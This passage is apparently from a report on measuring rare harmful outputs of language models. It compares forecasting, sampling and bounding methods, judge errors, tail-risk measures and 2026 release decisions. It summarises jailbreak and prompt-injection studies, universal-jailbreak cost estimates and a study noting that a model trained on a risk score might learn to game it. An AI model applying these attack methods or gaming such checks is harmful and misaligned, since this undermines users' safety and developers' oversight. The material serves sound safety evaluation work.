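Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which an evaluator can calculate without sampling any replies. Other wordings of the same harmful answer did not count. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, such as the name of an ingredient. Forecasts of the highest probability among up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when the forecast was just the highest probability in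 the small test.

They also forecast the share of prompts that would score above a threshold few or no test prompts had reached. A forecast from one test set was typically off by a factor of six or seven. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the error to a factor of about 2.4. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore comes from luck in the ten highest scores.

All the forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic or a small trial release to meet this condition, but acknowledge that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. An intervention makes the assumption less plausible because it can change which prompts users send.

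### Reaching the tail in stages

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Eshra and colleagues' method needs only prompts and replies, and they use it to study extremely long and repetitive replies. It divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones, a technique engineers developed to estimate how likely a structure is to fail.

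Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting shows how this works. About 10% of the prompts produced more than 878 tokens. Among prompts of that kind, 10% produced more than 1,719, and among those, 10% produced more than 8,118. About a third of the last group reached 20,000. The share of all prompts that reach 20,000 tokens is therefore about

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or 1 in 3,000.

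The program finds more prompts for each group by making small random changes to those that have already passed the cut-off and keeping the new versions that still pass. The whole estimate took 3,700 replies. With plain sampling, the researchers could have expected only one reply of that length among that many, too few for a useful estimate.

Eshra and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling in four cases. In each case, their method's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

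The method is hard to apply to harmful content because it needs a severity score that rises gradually. Reply length does this, but a judge that labels replies only as harmful or harmless provides no intermediate cut-offs. An evaluator could score each prompt by its probability of producing a harmful reply, though estimating that probability would take many replies per prompt. A judge that grades partial compliance might need fewer replies, provided that prompts that produce partly harmful replies tend to resemble those that produce fully harmful ones.

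One advantage of the method for before-and-after comparisons is that the evaluator can use exactly the same distribution of prompts both times. However, changing the surrogate, the language model that defines this distribution, changed some estimates more than fiftyfold. When Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 served as its own surrogate, an estimated 54.5% of prompts led it to produce very long replies, compared with 0.93% when a small Qwen model was the surrogate.

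A developer measuring an intervention should use a separate surrogate that the intervention doesn't affect. If the model served as its own surrogate and further training changed how it represents tokens, the prompts would change too. Eshra and colleagues suggest using the worst prompts to train a fix and then estimating the probability again, but they did not try this. A fair second estimate would need newly generated prompts, because the developer would have trained on the old ones.

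### Bounds that hold without a good estimate

Some researchers try to guarantee limits on the harm probability instead of estimating it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that turns a count of harmful replies into a lower and an upper bound. With zero harmful replies out of n, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. This upper bound is slightly above the 3/n given earlier because the method allows for errors in both directions.

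Searching directly for harmful replies can raise the lower bound above zero. All possible replies form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. The search follows branches that are fairly probable and whose activations point in a harmful direction. When it reaches a harmful reply, it adds that reply's probability to a running total.

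The total can't exceed the true harm probability, because it counts only harmful replies that the model can produce. A poor search gives a low bound, but the bound is still valid. Unlike a Clopper–Pearson bound, it can be wrong only if the judge makes errors. The best attack found by an attacker is similarly a lower bound on what is possible.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Plain sampling produced no harmful replies, which put the probability of one between 0 and 5.2%. With the same number of generated tokens, the search showed that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The search can therefore disprove a claim that an intervention has completely removed a harm, but the upper bound is still more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

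Lower bounds alone cannot show that a harm has become rarer. If the lower bound drops from one in a million to one in a billion after an intervention, the harm may have become rarer, or the search may have become worse at finding it. To show a reduction, an evaluator needs an upper bound for the new version that is below the lower bound for the old one. If the old version's lower bound is 4 in 10 million, this takes about 9 million replies from the new version with no failures.

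*How catastrophic is your LLM?* (2026) describes a method for bounding the risk of whole conversations, developed with researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The method arranges prompts in a network, linking those with related meanings, and treats a conversation as a series of prompts drawn from it. The simplest simulated attacker picks prompts independently, a second follows the links, and a third takes account of the conversation so far and steers towards a harmful request.

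A language model judges the replies, and the Clopper–Pearson method converts the number of successful attacks into bounds on the success rate. For one attacker, the lower bound against DeepSeek-R1 was over 70% in some cybercrime tests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were safer than the other models tested.

These bounds apply only to conversations drawn from the chosen network, so real attackers may do better. They also don't reduce the number of tests needed to measure a rare harm. Suppose attacks succeed in 40 of 100 conversations before an intervention and 20 of 100 after it. The 95% intervals are 30% to 50% and 13% to 29%. We can be at least 90% confident that both intervals are right, in which case the success rate fell by between 1 and 38 percentage points. If attacks instead succeeded in 1 conversation before and none after, the intervals would overlap almost completely.

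### Applying the methods to two versions

Angell, Jones, Eshra and their colleagues all tested their methods on finished models and did not measure the effect of an intervention. To measure that effect, an evaluator has to estimate the harm both with and without the intervention, and an error in either estimate distorts the difference. If two forecasts are each correct to within a factor of ten, the ratio between them could be wrong by a factor of 100, so an evaluator could not tell whether the risk had halved. Errors partly cancel if both forecasts use the same prompts and err in the same direction, but an evaluator can't assume this will happen.

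An evaluator using extreme-value forecasting has to fit the line separately for each version of the model, because an intervention can change the slope of the tail as well as its level. Suppose an intervention in the earlier example lowers the highest harm probability among 1,000 prompts from 0.1% to 0.01%.

| | Slope a | Highest among 1,000 prompts | Forecast for 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
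| Before | −4 | 0.1% | 11% |
| After, same slope | −4 | 0.01% | 5% |
| After, flatter slope | −2 | 0.01% | 40% |

Even if the slope stays the same, a tenfold improvement in the small test shrinks to a twofold one at the larger scale. If the slope becomes flatter, the intervention makes the worst prompt almost four times as dangerous, but an evaluator who reused the old slope would report an improvement.

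A successful intervention also makes the fit harder. If an evaluator samples 100 replies per prompt and the new version gives no harmful replies to most prompts, those prompts have an estimated probability of zero and no usable score. When fewer than ten prompts had a harmful reply, Jones and colleagues increased the number of replies from 100 to 500 per prompt. For the same reason, an evaluator may need to sample more replies per prompt after an intervention than before it.

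Importance sampling needs a proposal model that resembles both versions. The intervention may have changed how the model decides to refuse, so steering the old way may no longer bring out the harmful replies that remain. The estimate would then usually be too low, as in the example with two kinds of harmful reply, and the developer would mistake the error for a benefit of the intervention. Tuning a new proposal model for the new version reduces this risk, and plain sampling on the prompts with the highest estimates can reveal the largest errors.

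The developer can also use one set of sampled replies for both versions of the model, because only the numerator of each weight depends on the version. Each harmful reply gets two weights, one using its probability under the old model and one using its probability under the new model. Much of the sampling noise is then common to both estimates and cancels in the difference, as it does with paired prompts. The set still has to include any new kinds of harmful reply that the intervention introduced.

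A filter on the model's output is the easiest case because it doesn't change the model's own probabilities, so the weights stay the same. The developer adds up the weights of all harmful replies to get the harm before the filter, and the weights of the harmful replies that pass the filter to get the harm after it.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

Larger samples and better estimators cannot correct a harm judge that makes mistakes. Suppose that an intervention lowers the true rate of harmful replies from 0.01% to 0.001%, a fall of 90%. The judge catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. By the formula in the first section, the measured rates are:

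Before: 0.01% + 0.1% × 99.99% ≈ 0.110%

After: 0.001% + 0.1% × 99.999% ≈ 0.101%

The measured rate falls by only 8%, so detecting the change would take about 2 million replies per version, compared with 107,000 if the judge were perfect.

Subtracting the judge's error rate from the measured harm rate works only if the evaluator knows the error rate very precisely. If the evaluator subtracts 0.10% when the true figure is 0.11%, the resulting error of 0.01 percentage points is as large as the model's entire harm rate before the intervention. The judge's error rate may also differ between the two versions of the model, as in the first section's example.

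Rechecking the flagged replies is more practical. In a million replies from the old version, the judge would flag about 1,100, of which 100 are really harmful. In a million from the new version, it would flag about 1,010, of which 10 are really harmful. People could read all the flagged replies and find that the number of harmful ones fell from 100 to 10. Rechecking does not find harmful replies that the judge missed, so the judge should flag too much rather than too little.

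Such mistakes also affect the methods that need fewer replies. Importance sampling estimates the probability that the judge flags a reply, whether or not the judge is right. Extreme-value forecasts use only the ten highest scores, and if a judge consistently misreads the replies to certain prompts, those prompts are likely to produce some of the ten. The keyword check that Jones and colleagues used would flag a refusal that names a dangerous ingredient to warn the user about it.

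Judges can disagree widely about how often attacks succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak, and sampled 100 replies to each. The success rate was 100% when an attack counted as successful if any reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. It was 50% when a language model judged whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. With one reply per request, both scoring rules gave 0%.

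Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, but they count as successes under the first rule because they don't contain a refusal. Repeated attempts magnify such errors, so an intervention could remove every useful harmful answer and still leave the measured success rate close to 100%.

The two rules can also identify different attacks as dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight types of jailbreak on three models. An attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first under the refusal-phrase rule, with 96.0% success, and last under the language-model judge, with 2.7%. In 31 of 50 final replies, one model only translated the request back into English.

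Neither rule is always stricter than a third rule, which uses a classifier trained on human preferences. The translation attack had a success rate of 62.7% under the classifier, far higher than under the language-model judge. But an attack based on fictional scenarios had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the replies, so they could not determine how often each judge was wrong.

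## Which measure should decide whether an intervention is adopted?

The intervention in the 1,000-prompt example cut harm tenfold on all but the ten worst prompts and made no prompt more dangerous. If it had no drawbacks, a developer would have no reason to reject it, whichever measure they used. The measure matters when the intervention has drawbacks, such as more refusals of harmless requests, or when the developer has to choose between it and an alternative.

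Suppose the alternative to the broad intervention from the example is a narrow one that lowers the harm probability of the ten worst prompts from 0.90 to 0.09 and doesn't affect the other 990. The table compares the two.

| Change in | Broad intervention | Narrow intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.0243 | −0.0081 |
| Tail mean, worst 10% | −0.162 | −0.081 |
| Tail mean, worst 5% | −0.144 | −0.140 |
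| Tail mean, worst 2% | −0.09 | −0.35 |
| Highest harm probability | 0 | −0.70 |

A developer who wants to minimise expected harm would choose the broad intervention, and one who wants to minimise worst-case harm would choose the narrow one. A developer who wants to limit harm in the tail could choose either, depending on what fraction of cases the tail includes.

### Minimising expected harm

The argument for using expected harm is that every victim counts equally, whether the harm came from a common prompt or a rare one. If users send a million prompts a day, drawn at random from the list, the broad intervention reduces harmful replies from 36,000 to 11,700 a day. The narrow one reduces them only to 27,900, so a developer who chose it would accept 16,200 more harmful replies a day in order to fix ten prompts.

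Expected harm also lets a developer weigh safety against other costs. *RADE* (2026) proposes judging a system by the value it delivers minus the costs of computing, retries, human review and expected failures.

However, an attacker chooses prompts rather than drawing them at random. Someone who knows the ten worst prompts will send one of those, and it works 90% of the time both before and after the broad intervention. The intervention prevents 24,300 harmful replies each day but doesn't hinder that attacker. If the ten worst prompts also lead to the gravest harm, the fall in the average is misleading.

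This objection applies to averages that count all harmful replies equally. A developer can instead weight each reply by its severity:

expected harm = sum over prompts of (frequency × harm probability × severity).

A severity-weighted average can serve the same purpose as a tail measure. If harm from the ten worst prompts is 1,000 times as grave as harm from the rest, the broad intervention reduces expected harm per 1,000 prompts from 9,027 to 9,002.7, or by 0.27%, while the narrow one reduces it by 90%. The narrow intervention is the better choice whenever harm from the ten worst prompts is more than three times as grave as harm from the rest.

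It can also detect a reduction in grave harm that a tail mean of harm probabilities misses. Suppose the gravest harm comes from ten of the 900 mild prompts, and the broad intervention lowers their harm probability from 0.01 to 0.001. With the same weight of 1,000, the intervention lowers expected harm by 84%. Its tail effects are still the ones in the table, however grave that harm is, because the ten prompts are not in the tail.

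Expected harm is difficult to use as a measure because the developer has to know both severity and frequency. If the ten worst prompts are a hundred times rarer in real use than in the test, the broad intervention lowers expected harm by 21% instead of 0.27%. A hundredfold error in the severity weight would have the same effect.

Rating scales may be too narrow to use for weighting harms. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood and severity of harm to a user separately, each from 1 to 7. If a developer used such severity ratings directly as weights, the gravest harm would count at most seven times as much as the mildest. The broad intervention would then appear to lower expected harm by at least 27%, even if the true reduction were 0.27%.

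Many researchers don't measure severity. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 studies that tested language models by attacking them, and found that 66 reported an attack success rate but only 21 a harmfulness score. *RADE* deals with harms that nobody can put a value on by giving them separate limits, which the system must meet however much value it delivers. A developer who sets such limits is doing more than minimising expected harm.

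### Securing the worst case

Attackers don't send prompts with any stable frequency. Once they find one that works, they can reuse it and publish it for others. For a harm such as help with a biological weapon, one success may be enough, however many other prompts fail. On this view, the broad intervention achieves little until somebody fixes the model's responses to the ten worst prompts.

A worst-case guarantee would also remove the need to estimate how often each prompt occurs. If no prompt has a harm probability above 0.01, the average can't exceed 0.01 for any mix of prompts.

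Developers of language models can seldom give such a guarantee. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), any model based on deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes. If so, the highest attack success rate may be close to 100% before and after almost any intervention. The worst-case effect would then be close to zero for both a useless filter and an excellent one, so developers couldn't use it to rank them.

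The maximum also depends on a single result. It is too low if the search misses the strongest attack, and too high if the judge counts a failed attack as a success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated judge with human labels and found that the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks as successful. At that rate, 100 unsuccessful attacks have about a 90% chance of producing at least one false success.

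Lowering the maximum often means stricter refusals, which affect ordinary users. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, Astra would refuse about 220 more harmless requests than Sol for each additional harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the harm is, which a maximum doesn't measure.

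The trade-off can be avoided. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in broader tests, Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

### How hard is the model to break?

People who favour a worst-case measure can avoid the problem of the maximum by measuring how much effort an attack takes, for example by reporting the success rate at several attack budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model, because many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings. Total computation is difficult to compare because outsiders generally don't know how much a closed model uses.

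*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures the time to the first success, within a limit on the number of strategies and the number of turns per strategy. It uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. A standard summary in that field is the restricted mean. For attacks, this is the average number of attempts up to the first success, counting the full budget if none succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the budget is B attempts:

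restricted mean = [1 − (1 − p)^B] / p.

If an intervention lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, an attacker with 10,000 attempts will still almost certainly succeed. The overall success rate therefore barely changes, but the restricted mean number of attempts rises from about 100 to about 1,000.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort in one score by giving less credit to successes that needed more queries and none to failures. The score is easy to report but hard to interpret, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks succeed immediately or that they all succeed after enough queries to halve their credit.

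How many attempts an attack takes depends on what the attacker knows. In the 1,000-prompt example, an attacker who tries prompts at random needs an average of about 28 attempts for a first success before the broad intervention and 85 after it. These numbers are one divided by the average harm probability, so they add no information about the tail. An attacker who knows the ten worst prompts needs about 1.1 attempts both before and after the intervention.

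In a leaderboard from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues estimate the dollar cost of breaking a model. They count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, explosives, cyber, and radiological and nuclear. They made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

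| Model, July 2026 | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

Testing only for the existence of a universal jailbreak would not distinguish Grok 4.5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, although one costs almost five times as much to break as the other. But the dollar figures greatly overstate the protection against a skilled attacker, since 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5. The study also did not test attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The lower bounds for Claude and GPT therefore apply only to attackers who use the study's method.

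The judge missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified, so its errors probably make the models look harder to break than they are. At that rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold.

Measures of cost don't remove the need to consider severity. Ten of the expert attacks were universal for biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, the number of universal attacks was similar or larger for Grok 4.5. Whether Grok 4.5 is safer depends on how much more serious biological misuse is than misuse in the other areas.

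Another alternative to the maximum is a tail mean, the average success rate of the most successful attacks. For example, suppose the best ten of 1,000 attacks always succeed before an intervention. Afterward, one still always succeeds and the other nine succeed 10% of the time. The maximum stays at 100%, but the mean success rate of the best 1% of attacks falls from 100% to 19%. A mistake about one attack can change this mean by at most 10 percentage points. However, the tail mean understates the risk if attackers learn which attack still works.

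### Limiting the tail

A tail limit is a compromise between the other two positions. It focuses on the prompts on which the model is most dangerous, but it does not require a severity weight for each one or make the decision depend on a single prompt. A developer can set a limit on the tail mean and then choose the intervention with the lowest expected harm among those that meet it. With a limit of 0.25 on the worst 2% of prompts, the narrow intervention passes with a tail mean of 0.20 and the broad one fails with 0.46.

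*READY or Not* (2026) describes how to use a tail mean to decide whether an AI agent is ready for deployment. Before looking at the test results, the developer has to set the measure of loss, the fraction of worst outcomes to average, the highest tolerated average loss and the statistical confidence required. An estimate below the limit isn't enough, because it could be low by chance. This is a serious problem for small tests, since the worst 1% of 200 randomly sampled prompts is only two prompts.

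The result also depends on the reference distribution. In the 1,000-prompt example, the broad intervention has no effect on the tail mean of the worst 1%. If the evaluator adds 9,000 prompts that never produce harm, the worst 1% consists of 100 prompts instead of ten, and the tail mean falls by 60% even though the model and the intervention are the same. A developer could therefore make an intervention pass by testing it on a larger share of ordinary traffic.

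Nobody has a general rule for choosing what fraction of the worst results to average. Abhishek and colleagues use the worst 5% as their main safety comparison. For a model that receives a million prompts a day, that tail contains 50,000 prompts, and ten catastrophic responses would hardly affect its mean. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* leaves the choice of fraction for a particular use as an open problem and suggests basing it on data about people's behaviour or preferences.

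### Training a model to fail predictably

To enforce a tail limit before release, a developer must estimate risks that a test may be too small to show. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) propose training the model to make these risks easier to forecast. They use Jones and colleagues' method from the previous section, which extends a straight line through the highest risk scores in a small test.

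Schwarzer and Niekum first show that this forecast can be badly wrong. They tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. Some of the error in such forecasts comes from luck in the highest test scores, which affects every model in the same way apart from scale. The rest arises because the true tail may be curved or the test may lack a rare kind of dangerous prompt. These last two sources of error depend on how the model responds, so training can reduce them.

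The training method repeatedly splits a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. It uses the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, then adjusts the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, as happened in a trial without protection against this. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any part of the training signal that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

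The main language test was a game in which the model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. In a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, one kind of training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen, while training the model directly to keep the secret reduced the error less than sixfold. Both lowered the highest probability of a leak by a similar, very large amount.

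The advantage was smaller in a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The squared error fell 14-fold, compared with 15-fold when the researchers only trained the agent to perform better. When they also corrected each forecast for its typical error, the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error 3.2-fold, which means the typical error roughly halved. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

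Training on a risk score can also teach a model to do well on the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 of them leaked the password, and after training none did.

The language models that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and the main tests used artificial tasks. The method also needs a large set of scored prompts for training, so it is most useful to a developer who must make many later forecasts from small tests. It makes a tail limit easier to check, but the developer still has to decide where to set the limit.

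### Measures in 2026 release decisions

Developers first decide which safeguards a model needs by using capability thresholds, which are based on the worst a model could help someone do rather than how often it causes harm. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 could help with known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

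OpenAI published several kinds of measure to show that the safeguards work. Its account of preparing for the release gives an average: Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also gives success rates over repeated attempts. In Gray Swan's prompt injection test, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. In another test, where attackers could adapt over several turns, OpenAI counted the model as successful at a given budget only if it resisted every attempt.

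Some of OpenAI's averages are closer to tail means, because the company built the tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The tests cover an unknown fraction of real traffic, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also used a simple form of severity weighting in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, comparing how often each model's behaviour was flagged at severity 3 or above. Astra had about 53% fewer of these flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

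OpenAI aims to make universal jailbreaks require considerable time and effort from attackers. One part of its automated search for them used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. OpenAI added defences against the new jailbreaks the search found. Four outside organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model's abilities. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used an internal report on the safeguards in making its recommendation, and the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

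Anthropic released Opus 5.5 even though some average results were worse than before. The model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5 in single-turn tests. In tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. On cyber misuse, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and temporarily accepted more false alarms in return for a wider safety margin. One of its Risk Reports also covers Anthropic's evidence on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how they are fixed.

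A developer can respond to a fall in a model's robustness by changing its safeguards without abandoning the release. According to the system card quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models were less resistant to jailbreaks.

### Matching the measure to the harm

The best measure depends mainly on who chooses the prompts and how much damage one failure can do.

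| Kind of harm | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Common, minor harm to ordinary users | Average over real traffic | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Harms that differ in gravity, with known frequencies | Severity-weighted average | Results for a range of weights |
| Serious harm concentrated in a few prompts or groups of users | Tail means at fractions fixed in advance | Reference distribution and prompt-level effects |
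| Deliberate misuse with limited damage per success | Attack success at several budgets | The attacker's skill and the risk of detection |
| Catastrophic misuse, where one success may be enough | Cost to first success for a skilled, adaptive attacker | Search effort, and a lower bound if no attack succeeds |
| Rare, serious failures by AI agents | Severity-graded failure rates in simulated deployment | Forecast of the worst failures at full scale |
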